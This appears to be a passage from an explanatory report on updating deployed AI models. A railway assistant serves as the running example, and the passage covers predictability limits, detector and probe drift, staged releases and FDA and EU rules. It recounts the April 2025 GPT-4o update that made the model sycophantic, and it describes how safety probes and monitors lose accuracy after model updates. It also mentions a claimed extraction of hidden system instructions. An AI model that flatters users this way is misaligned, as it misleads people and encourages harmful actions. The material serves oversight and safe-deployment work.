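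Watching an AI agent in an old setting, however long, is often not enough to predict what it will do in a new one. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) prove this in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, even under generous assumptions. They assume that the agent acts as if it has an internal model of causes and effects, and picks the action this model rates best. They also assume that the agent is *grounded*, meaning that its model gives the right probabilities for the results of every action in the old setting. The observer knows those probabilities too, but can't look inside the agent.

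In their example, an agent chooses between two treatments, here called A and B. There are five equally common types of patient, and nobody can tell the types apart directly:

| Patient type | Blood pressure | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Level 1 | Fails | Works |
| 2 | Level 0 | Fails | Works |
| 3 | Level 0 | Works | Fails |
| 4 | Level 1 | Works | Works |
| 5 | Level 0 | Fails | Fails |

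Treatment A works for 40% of patients and treatment B for 60%, so the agent prefers B. Suppose a hospital wants to use the agent for patients who also take a second drug, which sets their blood pressure to level 1.

The old results cover this situation only for types 1 and 4, who were at level 1 already. Nobody has seen how the other 60% respond at that level, so the agent's choice depends on what its internal model assumes about them. Bellot and colleagues give two models that both fit everything the observer saw:

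| | A works at level 1 | B works at level 1 | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 20% | 80% | B |
| Model 2 | 80% | 40% | A |

The *preference gap*, Δ, is the difference between the results that the agent's model expects from two actions. For B over A, it is 0.6 in Model 1 and −0.4 in Model 2. To find the full range, let *p* be the share of patients who were already at level 1, and let *a* and *b* be the success rates of A and B among them. The remaining patients could all favour either treatment, so

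$$p(b-a)-(1-p)\;\le\;\Delta\;\le\;p(b-a)+(1-p)$$

Here *p* is 0.4, *a* is 0.5 and *b* is 1, so the gap could be anywhere from −0.4 to 0.8. Since the range includes both negative and positive values, the observer can't rule out either treatment. If more than two thirds of patients had been at level 1 from the start, with the same success rates, the whole range would be above zero and the observer could rule out A.

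An agent is *weakly predictable* in a new situation if the observer can rule out at least one action, whichever of the possible models the agent has. It is *strongly predictable* if the observer can rule out all but one. With two treatments, the two definitions are equivalent. With ten, the observer might rule out a dangerous treatment without knowing which of the other nine the agent will choose, which could be all a safety team needs.

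Bellot and colleagues also show that watching the agent in several settings can narrow the range. But if the agent learns only that something has changed, not how, the gap can be anywhere from −1 to 1, however much of its past behaviour has been observed. Small errors in the agent's beliefs make prediction harder too. In the treatment example, allowing for errors of up to 0.1 on one measure widens the range to between −0.55 and 0.88.

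These limits apply to an observer who knows only the agent's behaviour. They allow for every model that fits that behaviour, however odd, and a real system may well share more of its assumptions with the people watching it. An observer who knew part of the causal structure, for example, could narrow the range, but would have to get that knowledge from something other than the agent's past choices.

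The paper doesn't discuss updates, but an update that alters the agent's internal model seems to call for fresh observation. An update could replace Model 1 with Model 2 without changing anything the agent does in the old setting, so the agent would pass every test there and then switch from B to A for patients on the second drug. Watching the old version treat such patients wouldn't have revealed the switch. Similarly, even if the railway's old assistant coped well with last winter's snow, the staff should replay those conversations with the new one.

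### Safeguards for when forecasts run out

The staff can still try to notice a new situation and arrange a safe response. *Out-of-distribution detection* tries to identify inputs unlike those a model learned from. Some detectors measure how far the model's internal activity on an input lies from its activity on the training examples. Others treat an input as unfamiliar if the model gives a low probability to its best answer.

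Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) show in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that detecting unfamiliar inputs by their distance from familiar ones, or by the model's low confidence, has built-in errors. They trained a network to recognise planes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The network had never needed to learn what distinguishes a dog from a cat, and a distance-based detector separated the dogs from the familiar images with an AUC of only 0.537, barely better than guessing. Low confidence is also an unreliable sign that an image is unfamiliar, because a model can assign low confidence to a familiar but ambiguous image and high confidence to a strange one. Larger models and more data did not remove the problem.

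A language model has learned about far more than three kinds of object, but a question about a late ferry still looks much like one about a late train. No detector of this sort would flag the new refund law, because the passengers' questions haven't changed. The staff would have to learn about it from the news or by monitoring the assistant after release.

*Calibrated uncertainty* can help the assistant handle difficult questions. One method, conformal prediction, starts with a few hundred questions whose answers the staff know. They record the probability the model gives each right answer and set a threshold that 90% of these probabilities pass. For a new question, the model lists every answer whose probability passes the threshold. If the list has only one answer, it can go to the passenger, and if it has more, it can go to staff. The list should contain the right answer about 90% of the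 time, but only for questions like those used to set the threshold.

The assistant can also decline to answer. If a wrong answer costs £20 on average and passing the question to a person costs £4, the assistant should decline whenever its chance of being wrong exceeds 20%. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* distinguishes predictions made before a system runs from those made once its output is available. Judging an answer, especially its safety, is easier after seeing it, but the railway then has to pay for answers it discards.

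Passing a question to a person isn't always safe either. The same paper cites warnings that human oversight can create a false sense of security. An employee who has ten seconds to approve the assistant's draft will probably approve it. During a flood, staff may also get more questions than they can handle, so the assistant needs a simpler rule to fall back on. For example, the assistant could record each claim, give the passenger a reference number and leave the decision until later.

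Finally, ordinary software can impose *limits on actions* that hold whatever the model outputs. The payment system can reject any refund larger than the ticket price, and the booking system can withhold records until the caller has passed an identity check. Staff then don't need to predict whether the assistant would try to do either. They should also limit the daily total of refunds, because 1,000 mistaken refunds of £50 would cost £50,000. A strict limit can do harm in an emergency, for example by blocking hotel rooms for stranded passengers, so a manager must be able to lift it.

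### How an update can upset the safeguards

Limits built into separate software still work after the model's weights change. Detectors and confidence scores may stop working, because they usually depend on comparing a number from the model with a fixed threshold, and an update can shift all the numbers.

Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, measured how updating a model changes the false-alarm rate of probes that flag harmful requests. They set each probe's threshold to wrongly flag 1% of harmless requests, then replaced the model with an updated version and kept the probe and threshold the same. The false-alarm rate at least doubled in 10 of 18 comparisons and fell by at least half in one. In the worst case it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, or from about 1,000 to about 15,000 false alarms per 100,000 harmless requests.

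A developer who checked only the AUC, which never changed by more than 0.0058, would have missed this. Harmful requests still scored higher than harmless ones, but the scores of both had moved relative to the threshold. Resetting the threshold with stored harmless prompts brought the false-alarm rate back to its target in all nine comparisons from the first part of the study.

Fine-tuning can also damage the ranking itself. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, tested frozen probes in 2,520 combinations of model, update and other settings. After fine-tuning, the AUC fell by at least 0.05 in 43–54% of cases, depending on the method. After quantization, which stores the weights less precisely to save memory, it fell that much in only 1–3%. Probes for personal data were the most fragile, which is a serious problem for a railway whose most harmful mistake is revealing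 a passenger's movements.

Duan repaired the ranking in all 111 cases that needed it by mapping the new model's internal activity back onto the old model's. But when Shire and Kim tried one version of this repair, the false-alarm rate was still wrong by a factor of more than 1.5 in all 27 cases. The staff should therefore reset the threshold after any such repair.

Detectors of unfamiliar inputs have similar problems. ElAraby, Nashed and Paull (2026), in *TOOD*, taught image classifiers new classes in stages. With one method, accuracy on the first classes stayed high, but the AUC for telling them from unfamiliar images fell by 35 points. The average confidence score for the first classes had dropped from about 18 to 6, while unfamiliar images scored between 6 and 8. Adjusting the scores separately for each stage recovered most of the loss. It couldn't fix a separate problem with distance-based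 detectors, which arose because new classes had filled the space between known and unfamiliar images, cutting the typical distance by about 28%. Udayangani, Salim and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Continual Learning*, also note that the usual confidence scores tend to get worse as a system learns more tasks.

A model's calibration can get much worse while its accuracy barely changes. In *Continual Calibration*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026) fine-tuned language models on a series of tasks and used conformal prediction, which produces a list of possible answers to each question. They then checked how often the list contained the right answer. For Llama-3 8B, this share fell from 92% to 61% in the worst case, while accuracy stayed within three points of its starting value. Replaying old examples during training protected accuracy but not calibration. In one sequence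 with replay, accuracy fell by 1.7 points, while the share of lists with the right answer fell by 22.8. Setting a new threshold for which answers make the list, using 200 examples from each task that the model had not trained on, reduced a 33.1-point drop in this share to 1.8 points. Because this method needs examples from each task, it works only for tasks the developer already knows about.

Models that state their confidence in words have the same weakness. In one experiment in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026), ordinary fine-tuning worsened the Brier score of the stated confidence by 14.7 points, and a gentler method worsened it by 9.1. Fine-tuning can also improve a confidence score. According to *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026), fine-tuning on a set of reading questions made the average word probability a much better guide to which answers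 were good, but made another confidence score misleading. After every update, the staff should recheck whichever score their fallback relies on.

### Testing with withheld surprises

*Open-world AI* is the study of systems that face sudden changes outside their training or their designers' assumptions, and have to adapt quickly without help. These systems are hard to test because designers who invent the surprises can prepare for them. SAIL-ON, a programme that the US military's research agency DARPA ran from 2019 to 2023, dealt with this by separating the ten teams that built agents from the six that evaluated them.

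*Introduction to open-world AI* (Holder, Langley and colleagues, 2025) lists the programme's eight types of novelty, with examples from chess. An opponent might use a new opening, the board might gain columns, or capturing a piece might also remove one of the player's own. In each trial, an agent began with ordinary games, and the evaluators then changed something at a moment the agent couldn't know in advance. One measure divided an adaptive agent's performance after the change by an ordinary agent's performance before it. If the ordinary agent had won 80% of its games and the adaptive agent then won 60%, the score would be 60/80, or 0.75.

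Some agents did well without detecting a change because their approach never depended on the detail that changed. The railway can use the same idea, since an assistant that looks up the current refund rule every time doesn't have to notice that the rule is new. Secrecy makes the results hard for outside reviewers to check. In *NovPhy* (2023), a set of physics puzzles with unexpected changes, agents adapted less well than people.

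AI has improved enormously at this since then. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduced games that come without instructions or a stated goal. Of its 135 games, 25 are public and the organisers withhold the other 110, as *Schema* (2026) explains. People could solve all of them, while the best AI systems scored below 1% in March 2026. (The scoring is harsh. A system that takes 100 actions where a person takes 10 gets 1% for that level.)

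By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on 55 of the withheld games when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep. It scored 99.9% when the testing software also preserved its reasoning between moves, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports 100% for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, with software that also preserved its reasoning. A forecast should therefore also account for the software around the model.

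These games are new to the systems, but they are no longer a new type of game. Claude Opus 5 raised the record from 7.8% to 30.2%, and The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* points out that Anthropic developed the model after the format became public. Its improvement over Opus 4.8 was much smaller on a separate private set of puzzle games.

### Does better knowledge make behaviour easier to predict?

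There is a good argument that an assistant is easier to predict if it reliably works out what follows from its rules, because the staff can forecast its answer about the ferry by working out the right answer themselves. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* describes the extreme case, a system that always achieves the best outcome and is therefore perfectly predictable in that respect. GPT-6 Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules, and anyone who forecast that it would do well at a new one would nearly always have been right. Weaker models made odder mistakes. According to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 repeatedly mistook unknown games for familiar ones such as Tetris or Breakout.

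But a more capable learner can also surprise people in more ways. An assistant that can write to other companies and rebook journeys can do many things that nobody thought to list. The agent in the treatment example was fully competent in its old setting, and the observer still couldn't predict its choice in the new one. Progress can also be uneven. Opus 5 scored below Opus 4.8 on a private game that combined rules in a less familiar way, despite its stronger overall record. Being larger doesn't protect a model either, since the larger Llama-3 model that Shihab and colleagues tested lost more of its calibration than the smaller one.

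When a task has one right result and the system is trying to reach it, better-integrated knowledge probably makes it easier to predict whether the system will succeed. It helps less with predicting how the system will get there. Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, so a forecaster who imagined a typical person's moves would usually have been wrong. For a refund decision, the result is what matters, and teaching the assistant the rule's consequences should help. For an agent with many tools, the staff also care about what it does along the way, and greater ability is a reason to limit its actions more tightly.

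SAIL-ON and ARC-AGI-3 measure how well a system copes, not how well anyone predicted its behaviour, so they don't settle the question. The railway could run a small test with the 40 season-ticket cases it kept out of training. It would train one copy of the assistant on the refund rule alone and another on the rule and its other consequences. People who had seen both copies answer ordinary questions would then forecast each copy's answers to the 40 cases. If integration makes behaviour more predictable, their forecasts for the second copy should have a better Brier score than their forecasts for the first, and a better score than a forecast that gives the second copy's average success rate every time.

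## Releasing, monitoring and reversing updates

Suppose the railway's staff have repaired the new assistant, and it now passes a fresh set of cases on the refund rule and its consequences. A staged release takes longer than replacing the old version overnight, but it lets staff see how the new version behaves with real passengers before everyone depends on it.

### A staged release

The staff first freeze the new version and give it a label, such as 5.1. The label has to cover everything that affects the answers: the weights, the prompt, the documents, the search index, the tools and the thresholds of any detectors. If someone corrects a line of the prompt after the tests, the assistant becomes version 5.2, and the earlier test results no longer apply. Before release, the staff compare the files on the live system with the labelled ones, in case they installed something other than what they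 tested, a mistake that no test of the assistant would reveal.

Next they run the old and new versions side by side, which engineers call a *shadow run*. The new version answers a copy of each message, but passengers see only the old version's replies. The new version has no access to the payment system, so that no passenger is refunded twice. A shadow run reveals problems with questions that the test cases missed, and shows whether the new version is too slow on a busy day. In a week of 10,000 messages, the two versions might disagree on 600. If 450 of those are refund questions that the update should affect, the staff can start by reading the other 150.

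However, each conversation continues from the old version's reply, so the staff never see how a passenger would respond to the new one. To find out, they release the new version to a small, randomly chosen share of passengers and keep each one on it throughout. The staff can then see whether these passengers argue more, ring the helpline or come back with the same problem. They can also see whether employees who learned to trust the old version's drafts now approve the new version's mistakes.

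Releasing an update to a small share of users first is good for finding common problems. Such a small sample will probably miss rare problems, but it limits how many people they can affect before anyone notices.

As with the forecasts, the staff should decide in advance which measurements will stop the release. Suppose employees currently have to correct the assistant in 4% of conversations. For *n* conversations and a normal rate *p*, a simple limit is

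$$np + 3\sqrt{np(1-p)}$$

The limit is the expected number of corrections plus an allowance for chance. For 2,000 conversations, it is 80 + 26, or 106. If the new version's true correction rate is 6%, it has about a 90% chance of exceeding the limit. At 5% the chance is about 25%, so the staff need more conversations to detect a small decline in quality.

A stricter limit would cause too many false alarms. If the staff checked each day's results against a limit that a sound version exceeds on 5% of days, they would have a 51% chance of at least one false alarm in two weeks. They should also compare each day's results with the old version's, since a storm could push up corrections for both. The most serious failures need no statistical test, so a single disclosure of another passenger's bookings should stop the release.

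Throughout, the staff keep the old version ready to run and practise switching back to it. This limits the damage from anything the earlier steps missed. But switching back would also restore the 60-minute rule, so the staff need to prepare and test a third version, with the old weights and the new rule in the prompt. Once everyone is on the new version, the staff should keep rerunning the frozen cases and reading a random sample of conversations.

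### The withdrawal of a GPT-4o update

OpenAI had several of these steps in place when it updated GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, in April 2025. It still had to withdraw the update within days because the model had become sycophantic. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial on its own. One of them added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward signals used in reinforcement learning. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

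The automated test results generally looked good, but none of the tests in the release process measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned malicious users. In an *A/B test*, which compares two versions on different groups of people, the small number of users who received the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI favoured the measurements over their impressions and released the update.

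The A/B test was a poor check on this change because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the training had just rewarded the model for earning good ones. A model that had learned to please people would do well on such a test. OpenAI's first statement on the matter, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and not enough on how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. If the railway trains its assistant on passengers' ratings, it shouldn't rely on the same ratings to decide whether to continue a release.

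Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Fortune (2025) that the company's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, already had a whole section against sycophancy. But OpenAI lacked a test that could have stopped the release when the model broke that rule.

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April, and it reached everyone the next day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time. OpenAI watched early usage, internal signals and users' feedback for two days, and by Sunday it was clear something was wrong. Late that night it changed the model's hidden instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began returning to the previous version, which took about 24 hours because OpenAI had to keep the service stable.

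A slower release would have exposed fewer users to the update. But a small release helps catch problems only if somebody is measuring the right thing. A slower release might not have stopped this update, because OpenAI had already tried it on a small group and interpreted the results as positive.

It also helps to have an exact record of each version. Fortune reports that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the hidden instructions and compared them with those in use after the withdrawal, looking for changes that could have caused the flattery. Some of the differences may have been part of the repair, since OpenAI had rewritten the instructions on Sunday as a stopgap. OpenAI attributes the flattery to the training.

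OpenAI has since said that it will treat problems with deception, reliability or personality as reasons to block a release, even when the evidence is imperfect and the A/B tests look good. It also planned to add sycophancy tests, let volunteers try some versions early and announce even small updates. A minor update had mattered a great deal to people who ask ChatGPT for personal advice.

### What can be undone

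If the railway keeps its refund rule in a document store, staff can restore the old page, and the change takes effect with the next question. They still have to contact the passengers the assistant misinformed and delete any notes it made from the wrong page.

Restoring a saved copy of the weights is simple if the mistake was in the latest change. But suppose staff teach an assistant new fares in June, station names in July and a new complaints procedure in August, then find a serious mistake in the June material in September. If they go back to the May copy, they have to repeat the July and August training and test the result as a new version.

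They can't just subtract the June change, because the size of later changes can depend on it. In the two-weight network, which starts at (1, 0), the first update changes each weight by −0.5, giving (0.5, −0.5). A second update then trains the network to answer 1 when the input is (0, 1). Only the second weight affects that answer, so the weights move to (0.5, 1). Subtracting the first change gives (1, 1.5), and the network now answers 1.5 instead of 1. Without the first update, the second would have moved the weights to (1, 1), which gives the right answer.

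Staff can remove an adapter cleanly as long as they haven't merged it into the model's weights or trained another adapter on top of it.

A mistake can also spread to the next model if the railway has its assistant write replay examples for a successor, or trains the successor by distillation. Restoring the old assistant would not fix the successor. Reading the examples may not reveal the problem either, since a model can acquire another model's preference for an animal by training on strings of numbers the other model generated. The developer may have to train the successor again without the material that caused the problem, much as Anthropic left the business training out of Claude Opus 4.8.

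For every version, the staff should record which version it came from, what material they trained it on and which models, if any, wrote some of that material. When they find a mistake, they can use these records to trace every version that might have inherited it.

### Systems that keep learning after release

So far, the assistant has changed only when the staff changed it. Some systems also learn while in use, by adding to a memory or adjusting their weights, so their developers have no single released version to test.

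If an assistant keeps a separate memory for each of 50,000 passengers, it can behave in 50,000 slightly different ways. The staff could test it with 100 randomly chosen memories. If it passed every time, they could be 95% confident that no more than about 3% of the memories cause the failure they tested for, but about 1,500 passengers could still have a faulty assistant.

Copies that adjust their own weights drift away from the original and from each other. If each copy took 1,000 one-unit steps in unrelated directions, it would end up about 32 units from the tested version, and two copies would be about 45 units apart. These distances don't measure how differently the copies behave, but they are a reason not to assume that a test of one applies to the other.

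A system may also learn partly from its own earlier answers. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) describes this as a *feedback loop*, in which a model's outputs change the data it later receives. For example, the railway's assistant might wrongly refuse 10 out of 100 valid claims for missed connections. If two passengers appeal, an employee corrects their records, but the other eight claims stay on file as proper refusals. If the assistant learns from those files, it will learn to refuse similar claims. If the staff also draw their test cases from the files, they will mark those eight refusals as correct.

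To break the loop, employees need to check a random sample of decisions, whether or not anyone has complained. They should also keep some test cases that the assistant didn't help produce. The GPT-4o update involved a similar loop, because users' ratings of earlier replies helped train the model that wrote the later ones.

Meanwhile, the original approval covers less and less of what the system does. Suppose an assistant learns every night, and each night has a 1% chance of changing something that the approval depended on. After 30 nights, there is a 74% chance that the approval still holds in full. After 100 nights the chance is 37%, and after 300 it is 5%. (The 1% is invented, and real changes may not be independent.)

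A railway whose assistant keeps learning after release could collect what it learns and add it once a month as a labelled update, with the usual tests and staged release. Between updates, the assistant's memory could store a passenger's usual route or preferred language, but not rules about refunds or identity checks. The assistant would learn more slowly, but staff would know which version they had approved.

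### The FDA's change plans

Medical regulators face this problem because a hospital may use a device for years while its maker keeps improving the software. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets a manufacturer seek approval for a device and for future changes to it at the same time. The manufacturer sets out these changes in a *predetermined change control plan*. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes without a new application each time.

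The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) recommends that a plan have three parts. The first describes the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make. The second is a protocol for developing, testing and installing them, with pass marks fixed in advance. The third assesses the benefits and risks of the changes and how the manufacturer will reduce the risks.

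The current edition of the FDA's guidance, from August 2025, is final and keeps the same three parts. The FDA has also proposed a similar policy for medical devices in general, which was still a draft in May 2026. Guidance isn't binding, so a manufacturer can meet the legal requirements in another way. If a manufacturer departs from an authorised plan, however, for example by releasing a version that failed the pass marks, the device will generally count as adulterated and misbranded under US law, and the FDA can go to court or have it seized.

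A plan for software that estimates a patient's risk before surgery might look like this (the device and the figures are invented):

| Part of the plan | What the manufacturer commits to |
|---|---|
| Description of changes | Retrain the model once a year on recent patients, to improve its estimates for people over 75. Keep the same inputs, type of score and intended patients. |
| Protocol: test data | Use 5,000 patients from several hospitals that supplied no training data, with at least 1,000 in each age group. |
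| Protocol: pass marks | In every age group, predict a number of major complications within 15% of the actual number. Among patients who had complications and whom the old version rated high-risk, rate at least 98% high-risk again. |
| Protocol: installation | Label the version, tell doctors what has changed, start with one hospital and keep the old version ready. If the new version misses any pass mark, don't install it. |
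| Impact assessment | Expect better surgical planning for older patients. Check for worse estimates in younger ones, and for effects on other hospital systems that use the score. |

The first pass mark has to allow for chance. If 150 of the 1,000 patients in an age group would normally have complications, the actual number will typically differ from 150 by about 11. A limit of 15% of the expected number, or about 22 patients, allows for that variation and would still catch a large error. The second pass mark limits negative flips among the patients for whom they matter most.

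A plan to "improve the model as new data become available" would be too vague for the FDA to judge what the manufacturer might do. This plan also wouldn't cover using the score for children, for which the manufacturer would probably need a new application.

US law also prevents small changes from accumulating from one approval to the next. Many manufacturers bring a device to market by showing that it is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. If the older device has changed under a plan, the manufacturer must show equivalence to the version that the FDA cleared or approved before those changes.

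### The EU's rules

The European Union's AI Act classes some AI systems as high-risk, including some medical devices and systems used in recruitment. Before selling one, the provider must complete a *conformity assessment* to show that the system meets the Act's requirements. Article 43 requires a new assessment after any *substantial modification*.

Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's copy of the amended Act, gives the definition. A change made after release is substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the first assessment, and if it either affects the system's compliance or alters the purpose for which the provider had it assessed. In symbols, with *F* for foreseen, *C* for an effect on compliance and *P* for a new purpose, the condition is

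$$\neg F \land (C \lor P)$$

An unplanned repair therefore needs no new assessment if it affects neither compliance nor purpose. Recital 128, part of the Act's introductory text, is somewhat stricter because it covers any change that *may* affect compliance.

For systems that keep learning after release, Article 43 exempts changes that the provider determined in advance and the first assessment covered. Annex IV requires the provider to describe these changes in detail in the technical file and explain how it will keep the system compliant. Recital 128 describes learning as automatically adapting how functions are carried out, which seems broad enough to include an assistant that adapts through a memory while its weights stay fixed.

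Article 15 requires providers of high-risk systems that keep learning to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence the system's later inputs. Providers must also deal with any loops that remain. The Article doesn't set a numerical limit on bias.

As of December 2026, these rules are law but don't yet apply to most high-risk systems. The amendments, which came into force on 27 July according to National Law Review, postponed the start date. Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment, have until 2 December 2027, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* gives a date of 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, including medical devices. The amendments also let the European Commission limit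 some requirements, including those in Article 15, for regulated products whose own safety laws give at least as much protection.

It is still hard to tell routine maintenance from substantial modification. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), by CERRE, a Brussels think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, considers a retailer that uses AI to screen job applications. The retailer might retrain the model on the past year's applications, or lower the score needed for the shortlist without changing the model. Either change could alter which applicants succeed, and CERRE finds it unclear whether either would count as substantial. In June 2026 the Commission was still preparing guidelines on this.

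A change planned in advance can still be unsafe for other systems connected to the one being changed. In another of CERRE's invented cases, a hospital uses a surgical risk score much like the one in the table above. Its maker recalibrates the score under a plan declared in advance, and the estimates for elderly patients become more accurate. But a separate warning system on the wards uses the same score to set how sensitive its alarms are.

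Suppose that system raises an alarm at a heart rate of 110 for high-risk patients and 130 for everyone else. An elderly patient whose estimated risk falls from 6% to 4% might drop below a 5% cut-off for high risk. At a heart rate of 120, the old score would have triggered an alarm and the new one would not, although nobody has changed the warning system. (CERRE gives no figures for this, so these are invented.)

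The change to the score would probably not be substantial under the Act, and the warning system hasn't changed, so neither would need a new assessment. The hospital can still run the new score and the warning system together on recent patients before it switches over. If it finds missed alarms, the two manufacturers will need to agree on who should fix them, and CERRE treats who is responsible as an open question.
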